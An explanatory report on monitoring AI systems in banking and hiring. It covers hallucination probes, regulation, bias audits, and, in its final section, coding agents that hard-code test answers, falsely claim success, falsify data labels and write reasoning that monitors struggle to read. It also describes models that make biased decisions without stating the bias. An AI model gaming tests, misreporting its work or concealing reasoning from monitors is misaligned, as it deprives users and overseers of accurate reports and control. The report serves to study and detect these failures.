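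The first probe matters for hallucination because an agent that skips a lookup may answer from memory with an outdated price. Tatsat and Shater tested it on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded tasks from a public Nvidia dataset. It was right on 75% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, compared with about half for guessing. In a replay of the tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged roughly three quarters of these omissions. On the test data, the probe also predicted that a tool was needed on 225 of the 966 steps that needed none, so a reviewer would see many false alarms.

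The risk probe's 90% accuracy for GPT-OSS is barely better than the 89% it would have scored by rating every tool call "low", since 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. Of the 69 high-risk calls, the probe recognised 49 and rated 17 as low. The correct ratings came from groups of keywords, which counted authentication and outbound messages, for example, as high risk. A bank could apply such a list directly to the calls an agent proposes and hold high-risk ones for approval before they run. Tatsat and Shater contrast their monitor with logs that arrive after the action, but they do not compare it with this kind of check.

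A plain probe on the raw activations predicted both properties better than the sparse autoencoder features did on the held-out Nvidia data. Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse autoencoders because an auditor can look at the named features behind a warning. Some of the names are helpful, such as those of several top risk features for Gemma, which concern passwords and logging in. Others, such as "motivation / overcoming challenges" for GPT-OSS, would not help an auditor understand the warning.

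To check that the features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the top ones to zero and reran the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed four of the probe's ten decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only one for Gemma. This shows what the probe relies on, but they point out that it does not show what causes the agent to call a tool.

The paper tests two probes on benchmark data. It only proposes the part that would act on their results by allowing a step, sending it for review or blocking it. It gives no results from a bank's live traffic, and moving to a second benchmark showed that the thresholds would need to be set again.

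### The US guidance

Tatsat and Shater hoped from the start that this kind of research would help with regulation. Their earlier paper with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), especially emphasized meeting regulators' demands for interpretability. In the United States, however, the main guidance on models does not require generative AI to be interpretable.

That guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even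 for the models it covers.

The guidance covers statistical credit models but not chatbots that answer questions about filings. A bank could still borrow its main ideas. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, and the nearest equivalent for a financial chatbot is checking a sample of its answers against the filings. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A probe score could support this if the bank keeps checking that high scores go with wrong answers. Attribution fits best in validation before use, where the Federal Reserve mentions "interpretability measures" as a practical option for some models.

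The guidance also covers models from vendors, who may withhold code and data. Banks are still expected to monitor these models and analyse their outcomes. If regulators applied the same expectations to language models from vendors, banks would have to rely mostly on testing outputs.

In its bulletin on the guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 4 November, it separately released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners titled with the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC describes the framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems, which makes it the closest thing to federal guidance on monitoring them.

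Under this framework, the strength of the controls could depend more on the consequences of failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. Performance monitoring may cover both average results and rare events that could do serious harm, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Ranking answers for review suits the monitoring of rare events quite well. But this framework creates no enforceable requirements either, so a bank can use a probe as supporting evidence but doesn't have to.

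State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is binding, but its relevant duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. In banking, the main high-risk use is assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act does not list answering analysts' questions about company filings as high-risk, so a monitor like Wang's would normally be voluntary.

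The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring loan applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The bank then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may have no way to read the model's activations.

Five duties bear on monitoring and explanation:

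- Logging (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
- Information for deployers (Article 13): the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, its ability to help explain its output.
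- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to interpret the output, resist relying on it automatically, and override or stop the system.
- Post-market monitoring (Article 72): the provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. Deployers have a monitoring duty of their own under Article 26, which banks meet by following the governance rules in financial law.
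- Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86): a person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under the 2024 text, all five apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first three until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the dates of Articles 72 and 86, but it would also delay the definition of a high-risk system, which both articles depend on. Lenders therefore have to check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply to them.

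The Act doesn't prescribe a probe, an attribution method or any particular output test, so how far each would count as evidence is a matter of interpretation:

| Duty | Probe score | Attribution | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Useful extra entry | Useful extra entry | Cannot replace the log |
| Information for deployers | Only with its error rates | May help explain an output | Yes, for accuracy |
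| Human oversight | Yes, to choose what to check | Weak on its own | Yes, to show known limits |
| Post-market monitoring | As an early warning | As an early warning, with little proof that it works | Yes |
| Explanation of a decision | No | Only if the bank has tested its faithfulness | Yes, if it changes one input at a time |

Output tests fit the rules best because several of the duties concern how the system performs, and a bank can run these tests on a rented model. A probe is most useful for human oversight. No team can read every answer, but a probe can rank answers so that reviewers first check those most likely to contain errors. The bank would have to tell reviewers how many errors the ranking misses, or a low score could encourage the automatic reliance that Article 14 warns against.

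A probe score doesn't help a rejected applicant, because a score of 0.8 for "likely error" doesn't show whether income or debt led to the refusal. Attribution methods identify such factors, but a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that they are a poor guide to what the applicant could change. Rerunning the application with a different income is more reliable, and the same method can expose bias in loan decisions.

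## Hiring decisions: bias that the written reasoning leaves out

In paired-input testing, an auditor submits the same application twice with one detail changed and compares the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 experiment on human employers, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Auditors of language models can run thousands of such pairs in an afternoon and read the reasons the model gives for each decision.

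### Fair on simple tests, biased on realistic ones

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés from people in information technology. They varied only the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White and a male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias:

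- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning not to discriminate for or against any group, because of the legal consequences
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement of fairness principles

With a plain prompt, these instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more like one an employer might use by naming the company and the job's location and pasting in a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from about 2 points to 11. The largest gap was 12 points, and every gap that emerged favoured Black over White candidates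 and women over men.

The size of the gap depended on the prompt in ways that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write their reasoning before answering, but came back when Karvonen and Marks added a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and later introduce bias by adding a sentence about high standards. Employers need to test the exact prompt they use in production and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

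Removing names from the résumés doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. College is an imperfect proxy for race, since colleges also differ in prestige, but the models' activations, described below, provide some evidence that race influenced their choices.

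Even the realistic prompts lacked a detailed job description, which nearly every employer would include. Without a list of requirements, the models had a lot of discretion, and this may have given the name more influence than it would have in practice.

### What the reasoning said

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. In the conditions where the decisions were biased, they found no reasoning that mentioned either. But the prompt had asked for only one or two sentences, which left little room for a full account.

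A test of Claude 4 Sonnet is more convincing because the model had been trained to reason at length. Under a selective hiring rule, the model's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and for female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the reasoning for those decisions acknowledged race or gender.

One of the 63 belonged to an engineer with about twenty years of mostly military and government experience. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview because the skills were "transferable". Under the name Todd Baker, the candidate was rejected, partly for having mainly military and government experience. Both answers listed that experience and the résumé's format as concerns, but they differed in how much weight the concerns received. A recruiter who read only one of the answers would have found nothing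 odd in it.

### Editing the model while it runs

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. Their method first finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to the attribute. To do this, they ran the model on short invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, in versions for different groups. They averaged the activations for each group, as Lee and colleagues did for true and false answers, giving r₊ (White, for example) and r₋ (Black), and took the scaled difference:

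d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each activation, so the division stops activations that always vary a lot from dominating the result. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. They then shortened or lengthened d to length 1, which gives the direction u. The reading of any activations v along this direction is the product v·u. The neutral midpoint is halfway between the two groups' average readings:

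b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

While the model reads a résumé, the software shifts the activations so that their reading equals the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose White-sounding names give an average reading of 4 and Black-sounding names an average of 2, so the midpoint is 3. The software lowers one résumé's reading from 4.6 by 1.6 and raises another's from 1.8 by 1.2, so both become 3. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The method, called affine concept editing, does this for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

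After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had computed the race direction from scenarios that did not include these colleges. This is their best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

The edit had a cost, which varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and the last two columns give the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompt:

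| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the edit only moved both groups to a rate somewhere between their old ones, the average could change by at most half the gap. The largest gap they found for any combination of model and prompt was 15 points, which would allow a change of 7.5 points, but Gemma's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit evidently made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to recheck whom it accepts as well as whether it is fair.

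It is also unclear how well one direction works on new prompts. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for a subspace of directions that encodes race (500 dimensions for Gemma 2B). Averaging out race within this subspace reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the correction could fail when the admissions prompt used a different template or stated the applicant's race outright. Karvonen and Marks had better results with a simpler method, perhaps because their models were about ten times larger. Given both results, operators have good reason to test the edit on their own prompts.

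### Could the same direction serve as an alarm?

Affine concept editing changes decisions but does not identify which ones were biased. Flagging applications where the reading v·u shows that the model strongly represents the applicant's race would not reliably identify them either, because, as with the hallucination probes, a model can represent race without using it.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, show how badly such an alarm could misfire. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved only the application with the White-sounding name in 12 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 10, a nearly even split. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew steadily across the layers until just before the last one. An alarm based on this difference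 would respond to one group's names even though the model's decisions were fair.

The difference can still affect decisions. When Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers, nearly all approved applications with White-sounding names became refusals. Pushing refused applications in the opposite direction had almost no effect. An attacking LLM also found system prompts that brought out a bias without any change to the model. One prompt, which asked for "social credibility" and mentioned names and regional markers but not race, produced approval rates of 37.6% for White-sounding names and 10.0% for Black-sounding ones. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its decisions. That makes sense as a test of how easily bias could emerge, but the same internal difference was present when the decisions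 were fair, so an operator can't use it to establish that bias has occurred.

An alarm triggered by a model's internal representation of race could also miss bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative words. The 70B version trained as an assistant linked "black" with the negative words 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the version without that training. In a smaller model from the same family, they found that the assistant represented the two words as colours and hardly as races. When they inserted activations that made it represent race, biased answers fell from 97% to 71%. Sun and colleagues suspect that a model applies its training against bias only when it recognises that race is involved. In this test, a weaker representation of race went with more bias, though pairing words is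 very different from screening applicants.

A better alarm would run each application twice, once with the edit and once without, and flag it if the decision changed. This would test whether the model used the information, but it would double the computation. With a model like Gemma-3 12B, many flags would also be unrelated to race, because the edit makes the model more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks did not test this alarm. They tried to predict from a model's internal features whether it would become biased under realistic prompts, and saw a suggestive correlation, but they had too few models to draw a conclusion.

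### Searching for biases that nobody listed

To compute a direction for race, somebody first has to suspect race. The pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues present in *Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for biases without a list of suspects, and it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. They define an unverbalised bias by two conditions:

- Changing an attribute of the input shifts the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain.
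- The written reasoning gives the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Merely repeating the attribute from the application does not count as giving it as a reason, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

The pipeline works as follows:

1. Group similar applications and pick 30 varied ones. An LLM reads these, without seeing the tested model's answers, and suggests attributes that might sway a decision.
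2. For each attribute, a second LLM writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
3. Another LLM checks a sample of the pairs for other differences, and the pipeline drops an attribute if too many pairs fail.
4. Drop any attribute that the tested model already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.
5. Run the pairs through the model in growing batches. Stop early on an attribute when the evidence is already strong, or when it has almost no chance of becoming significant.
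6. Drop any attribute that the reasoning gives as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions, and report the rest that are significant.

The check in step 3 removed 42% of the attributes. It removed résumé length because the LLM could not shorten a résumé without deleting achievements, and preferring achievements is reasonable.

To find out what the pipeline misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. In half of the cases they instructed the model to hide the bias from its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified them as mentioned in the reasoning.

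### Counting the decisions that change

The significance test in the pipeline is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose two decisions differ. If b pairs flip one way and c flip the other, the version of the formula that Gao and colleagues give is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Without any bias, b and c should be about equal. The larger χ² is, the less likely it is that chance produced the imbalance.

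Here is an invented example. A bank submits 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant belongs to a minority or a majority religion:

| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,200 | 220 |
| Minority version rejected | 128 | 952 |

The model approves 1,420 of the minority versions (56.8%) and 1,328 of the majority versions (53.1%), a gap of 3.7 points. The test excludes the 2,152 pairs with matching decisions. For the other 348, χ² is 91² / 348, or about 23.8, and a value this high would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

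The bank would also have to correct for the number of attributes it tests. With a cut-off of 5%, testing 100 harmless attributes would produce about five false findings. The pipeline therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of attributes. For 100 attributes, the cut-off becomes 0.05%, which the invented result still meets easily.

A test with only 250 pairs would have missed the same bias. In the same proportions, about 22 decisions would flip one way and 13 the other, giving a χ² of 1.8. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 18% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that a test with 1,600 pairs and a strict significance cut-off of 0.1% would reliably detect a gap of about 4.6 percentage points, assuming that a fifth of the pairs flip.

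The example also shows why bias is hard to find by reading one explanation. Most of the decisions that flip are probably close calls, where the model can give sensible reasons either way. In live use, the bank sees only one version of each application, with one set of reasons. Even if it reran an application and the decision changed, that would not prove bias in that case, because 128 decisions changed in the opposite direction. If those 128 are ordinary variation, and such variation is equally common in both directions, religion made the difference in only about 92 of the 220 decisions that favoured the minority version, and there is no way to tell which ones.

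Both versions in each pair have identical finances, so income and debt can't explain a difference in their approval rates, as they might in a comparison of real applicants from each group.

### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The number of models with at least one unverbalised bias of each kind was:

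| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish skills (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. They were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks reported, partly because the models always reasoned before answering.

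Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point bias towards loan applicants from minority religions easily met both conditions. Its ethnicity bias was larger, at 6.0 points, but its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped cases, compared with 12.4% for religion. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, the model found the income implausible, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When he was described as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

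Most lists of suspected biases would omit some of these findings. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, for a job that did not require it. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish had the largest effect in three, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models responded partly to the ethnic association and not just to the language skill, though the follow-up was too small to be sure.

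A model can be unfair even if the pipeline finds no unverbalised biases in it. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in admissions, largely because it discussed race openly. It mentioned applicants' minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour. A monitor that reads the reasoning would catch much of this in Grok but miss it in GPT-4.1. Similarly, the pipeline excluded religion for the other six models because their reasoning cited it too often, so the results do not show whether religion changed their loan decisions.

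A third of the confidence intervals the paper reports for the effects include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the intervals come from a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing and makes them too wide. For religion, the printed interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. In the invented example, which has nearly the same gap, an interval that uses the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.1 points.

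### Which method does what

| Method | Finds unexpected biases? | Works on one live decision? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | Only if the model states them | Yes, but misses most of these biases | Reasoning text |
| Paired test of a chosen attribute | No | Can show that a decision changes, but not that it is biased | Inputs and decisions |
| Pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues | Yes, if an LLM suggests the attribute | No | Inputs, decisions and reasoning text |
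| Edit of Karvonen and Marks | No | Reduces bias in every decision without flagging any | Weights and activations |

An operator that hosts an open model could combine the last two methods. The pipeline would find a bias, the operator would use its pairs to compute the group averages for the direction to edit, and a new paired test would show whether the edit had worked. This makes sense for race or religion, which should play no part in a loan decision. It is riskier for an attribute like good English, which matters in some jobs, because the edit would remove the information even where the employer needs it.

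An operator that rents its model can't make the edit, but it can run the paired tests. A sensible routine would be to create pairs from recent applications, submit them with the production prompt, and repeat this on a schedule and after every change of model or prompt. This is a release test repeated in production, and it is better suited to bias than any alarm that checks one answer at a time.

### Newer models and the limits of pairs

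The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent audits have found smaller gaps. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The applications for jobs, loans and emergency care differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points.

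This is encouraging, but it doesn't show the problem has gone away. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and the older models also looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added company details and a selective rule. Nobody can assume the newer models would pass that harder test until someone runs it on them.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a flaw in audits that show a model several matched candidates side by side. The models nearly always identified these as fairness tests, and they ranked otherwise identical candidates equally every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. Such an audit cannot show how the model treats real applicants. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time. In these disguised tests, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic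 difference did, or more. Karvonen and Marks, and Arcuschin and colleagues, avoid the side-by-side problem by showing the model one version from each pair at a time.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares cues such as explicit labels and dialect, and finds that they aren't interchangeable. A model that is fair to candidates with Black-sounding names may still treat someone who writes in a Black American dialect differently, so an audit that finds no bias with one cue doesn't rule out bias with another.

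### Whether developers wanted this direction

One objection is that these biases may not be failures. A developer can expect far more criticism if its model appears to disadvantage Black people or women than if it appears to favour them. The developer may therefore have accepted some bias in their favour as a margin of safety, and would have little reason to want the model to mention this in its reasoning. If so, hiring is a poor example of reasoning that leaves out behaviour developers tried to remove.

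Nobody outside the companies can rule this out, but the lean could also be an accident. Developers may have trained against the prejudice in internet text and overcorrected. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest this explanation for the unverbalised gender and race biases they found, which all pointed the same way, but say they have no direct evidence for it. The models may instead have picked up the lean from the companies in the prompt, if they associate those companies with diversity programmes. Karvonen and Marks tested part of this idea by deleting all the language about diversity from Meta's description, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also found a lean in the same direction with Palantir and a job in Texas.

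The direction of the bias also varies between models. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, Gemma 2B's admission rate was about 15 points higher for White applicants than for Black ones. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap, including GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. Gao and colleagues think that changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal, which could have been deliberate or accidental.

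For an employer, the developer's intention makes little difference. One of the four instructions in Karvonen and Marks's prompts forbade favouring disadvantaged groups, so a model that favoured them was violating its operator's instructions. The employer also can't predict which group the next model will favour. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini would have changed a 2.1-point gap in favour of White-sounding names into a 0.6-point gap in favour of Black-sounding ones. Employers therefore have to test for gaps in both directions.

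## Agents that misreport their work: written reasoning and internal signals

A software company asks a coding agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but miscounts in leap years. The project's tests check three pairs of dates. The agent can't find the fault, so it adds three lines that return the expected number for those pairs. It then reports that it has fixed the function and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but the function still has the same fault for every other pair of dates.

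Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent meets the measure of success without doing what the user wanted. The name comes from training, where a model earns rewards for results such as passing tests and can learn shortcuts that earn the same reward. An agent can also misreport more crudely, by claiming that tests passed when it never ran them. An operator can catch that by comparing the report with the log of the agent's tool calls. The log doesn't reveal the hard-coded dates, because the test did run and pass. To detect them, someone has to read the code or find out what the agent was doing when it wrote it.

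### A second model reads the reasoning

Agents usually write reasoning between their actions, and another model can monitor them by reviewing both. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as the typical arrangement. The monitoring model's instructions list the kinds of trouble to look for, and it returns a category and a severity. If the severity is above some threshold, a person looks at the case or the software stops the agent.

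With the date function, the reasoning might include a line like "the test only covers three pairs, so I'll return those values directly". A monitor that reads this line doesn't need to be able to handle leap years or repair the function. A weaker model can therefore check a stronger one, which is the method's main attraction.

OpenAI monitors all external traffic in which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost".

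Before the release, OpenAI estimated how often the monitor would find trouble. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, the researchers took 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new last turn while another model simulated the tools. The monitor graded the results from 0 to 4:

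| Severity | Meaning | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Milder trouble, such as overstated confidence or success | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 | Something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| 4 | Part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

The first row matters most to an operator worried about misreported work. The monitor mildly flagged the newer model on about one task in seven. Not all of these were misreports, since the monitor tracks 11 categories of trouble, and its flags can be wrong. The rates also apply to OpenAI's engineers and may not hold for its customers. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge shown Astra's simulated turn beside the original mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

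Two other tests in the same system card measure only misreporting. In one, the researchers counted false statements in the agent's final message about a coding job, such as false claims about completed actions or checks. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In the other, the agent needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used maximum reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model write more before it answers. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute rates.

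Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found an even larger difference. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the testers followed up, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld the correction. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, partly because the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test.

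### Monitorability and how to score it

The number of flags a monitor raises depends on how many problems occur and how many of them it can detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict particular features of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor can infer more from the same reasoning, and some agents write reasoning that is more informative to any monitor.

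OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property: the researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether the code games its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

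The date function would belong to the third type. A program could test the function on a thousand other pairs of dates to see whether the repair was genuine, and the researchers could then check whether the monitor had classified it correctly.

To score the monitor, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a metric called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. The two numbers in the mean are the true-positive rate (TPR), another name for recall, and the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of good runs that the monitor leaves alone. Squaring removes the square root, so the score is their product:

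g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose an agent does 200 coding jobs, cheats on 100 and does the other 100 honestly. Four monitors would score as follows:

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs not flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

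The multiplication stops a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same answer. If only 5% of jobs involved cheating, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time but score 0.

But an operator needs the two rates separately. A monitor that caught 90% of the cheating and cleared 80% of the honest runs would also score 0.72, but would raise twice as many false alarms as the one in the table. The score also doesn't depend on how common cheating is. If 1% of runs involved cheating, only about 7% of the flags from the monitor in the first row would be correct.

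Some of OpenAI's scores also rest on very few cases. Outcome tests need only three bad runs for a result to be reported, and in one test two missed cases noticeably lowered a model's score. Operators who host a model can take their own measurements, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

In results from December 2025, monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could see an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and saw no material decline. Monitoring was clearly weak on a test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to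 please the user and its reasoning seldom reveals this.

A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This requires more computation and a small loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be accidental. An operator can also ask the agent afterwards whether it did anything questionable, and have the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. This helped most when the agent had reasoned little the first time. Reading the reply alone helped less, which fits with Apollo's experience of an agent that repeated its false claim when questioned.

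### Astra's reasoning reveals less

By September 2026 the results had changed. OpenAI ran a slightly extended set of tests on Astra, with Sol as the monitor, and found Astra's reasoning less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. A monitor with access to everything, like the one used on live traffic, also did worse on Astra than on Sol. Only the monitor limited to actions and outputs did better on Astra, and some of that gain came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

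Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and leaving out what the monitor needs. Where Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap largely closed on several tests but not all. On the Impossible Coding Tasks set, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as a way to bypass the constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary modular code. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's description gives a monitor less reason to flag the workaround.

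Part of the drop in simulation flags from Sol to Astra could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, these counts would mean that the monitor caught only 70% as many mild cases and 47% as many serious ones for Astra as for Sol. A loss of detection that large would be surprising. The case of the missing search tool is also evidence that Astra really has improved, because a grader can tell from the final message alone whether the agent admitted the problem. Astra probably misreports its work less often and is also harder to catch when it does, in which case the counts overstate the improvement by an unknown amount.

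Any operator that changes models faces the same problem. If the monitor raises fewer flags after an upgrade, the new model may be misreporting less, or the monitor may have stopped working. The operator can find out by giving the new model jobs whose outcome a program can verify, including a few that nobody could complete honestly, and measuring again how many failures the monitor catches.

The decline will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architectural changes increase what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect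 but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

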